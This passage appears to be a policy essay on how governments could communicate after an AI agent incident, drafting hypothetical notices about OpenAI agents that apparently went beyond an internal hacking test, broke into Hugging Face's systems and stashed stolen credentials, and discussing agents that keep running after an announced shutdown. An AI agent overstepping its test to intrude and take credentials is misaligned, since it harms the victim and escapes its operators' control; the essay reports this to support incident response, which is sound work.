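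A visible shutdown is an awkward way to prove that the sender lost control of the agent. Ending the harm matters most on the first day, but a shutdown also shows that the sender could have ended it earlier. A state that has truly lost control may be unable to shut the agent down at all. If the sender announces a shutdown for noon and the agent carries on, the victim may conclude that the sender lied, when it was only too optimistic. The sender would be wiser to promise only an attempt and ask the victim to report what it sees.

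Access for foreign experts is the most convincing offer because it is the hardest to control, so governments seldom make it. In 2022, India refused a joint investigation of its stray missile. Limited access has precedents, however. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to settle a dispute about measuring methods, and neither side had to hand over a bomb design. For an AI incident, a few experts could read the relevant logs in a guarded room, on computers without a network connection, with the parts about other customers blacked out by the developer. A third country that both sides trust could send the experts instead, though one with the skills may be hard to find.

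The victim state also has secrets to protect. If it sends the developer state a server name, it reveals how much its investigators can see, and a guilty government would use that to hide its role. The victim can start by sending an address and a time, then send more once the answers prove useful.

The line also has to remain reliable during the incident. An AI agent in a ministry's network might read the ministry's email, and a third party who wanted a war could send false notices in a government's name. Separate equipment and agreed codes make both harder. Kelly and colleagues' institute is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis.

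### Three notices for July 2026

Suppose Hugging Face had been a ministry in a country on bad terms with the United States, and each government had a staffed notification centre. What could the US government truthfully have written to the other?

On July 16, the ministry announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken into its systems. OpenAI does not know the agent is its own, so the US government knows only what is in the announcement.

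> We have read your ministry's statement that an autonomous AI agent entered its systems. We do not know whose agent it was, and we have not ruled out that it came from the United States. We are asking American AI companies to check their records. Please send us any times and addresses you can share. We will write again by noon on July 18, even if we have found nothing.

A denial on July 16 that any American organisation was involved would have been tempting and sincere, but four days later it would have made everything else the official wrote less credible. Sending the July 18 message would have shown that Washington keeps small promises, even though the message would have had nothing to report, because OpenAI's own security alert came only on July 19 and its staff did not connect it with the victim.

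By July 20, OpenAI has concluded that its agents were probably responsible and has found stolen credentials in their files.

> OpenAI, an American company, concluded today that its AI agents probably caused the intrusion. The agents were taking an internal hacking test. The company received a security alert about them yesterday but did not connect it with you. Its staff have found credentials for your systems in files that the agents stored with an outside company. We list the accounts below so that you can cancel them at once. We do not yet know everything that the agents reached. We have told the company to keep all its records, and we attach a hash of the agents' logs.

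The ministry can check part of this within minutes, because it has already cancelled two of the credentials on the list. The match shows that the sender has identified the right agents, but not who wanted them there. The word "probably" lets Washington correct the finding without having misled anyone if the company turns out to be wrong. The sentence about the missed alert is embarrassing, but the ministry would otherwise find out about the alert later.

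On July 21, OpenAI publicly names its models. The next notice is based on the assumption that the two sides have compared their records by then, as the companies apparently had.

> OpenAI publicly named its models as the source today. The same storage account appears in your records and the company's, and your records also contain the name of one of the company's servers. We now regard the link as established. The company is still working out why the agents went beyond their test and whether they entered other systems. We know of no order from any American agency to enter your ministry. We do not expect you to take our word for it, so we offer to show two of your experts the test plan and the agents' instructions, which date from before July 11, and the logs of everything the agents did in your systems.

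A hostile reader could still say that American spies wrote the test plan as cover. But the ministry could compare the offer with its own records, which show that the intruder had a narrow interest in hacking tests and only simulated destructive commands.

Officials in Washington would probably argue longest over the last sentence of the notice. The main model was an unreleased prototype, and a rival could learn from its logs exactly how well the model could hack. Officials might offer the instructions but hold back the logs. That would protect the model and still give the experts the documents that bear most directly on intent.

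This assumes Washington would have known in time. California's reporting law would probably not have required OpenAI to tell any authority, because nobody was hurt. Unless OpenAI had called the government on July 20, the duty officer would have learned the answer from the public announcement a day later, at the same time as the ministry.
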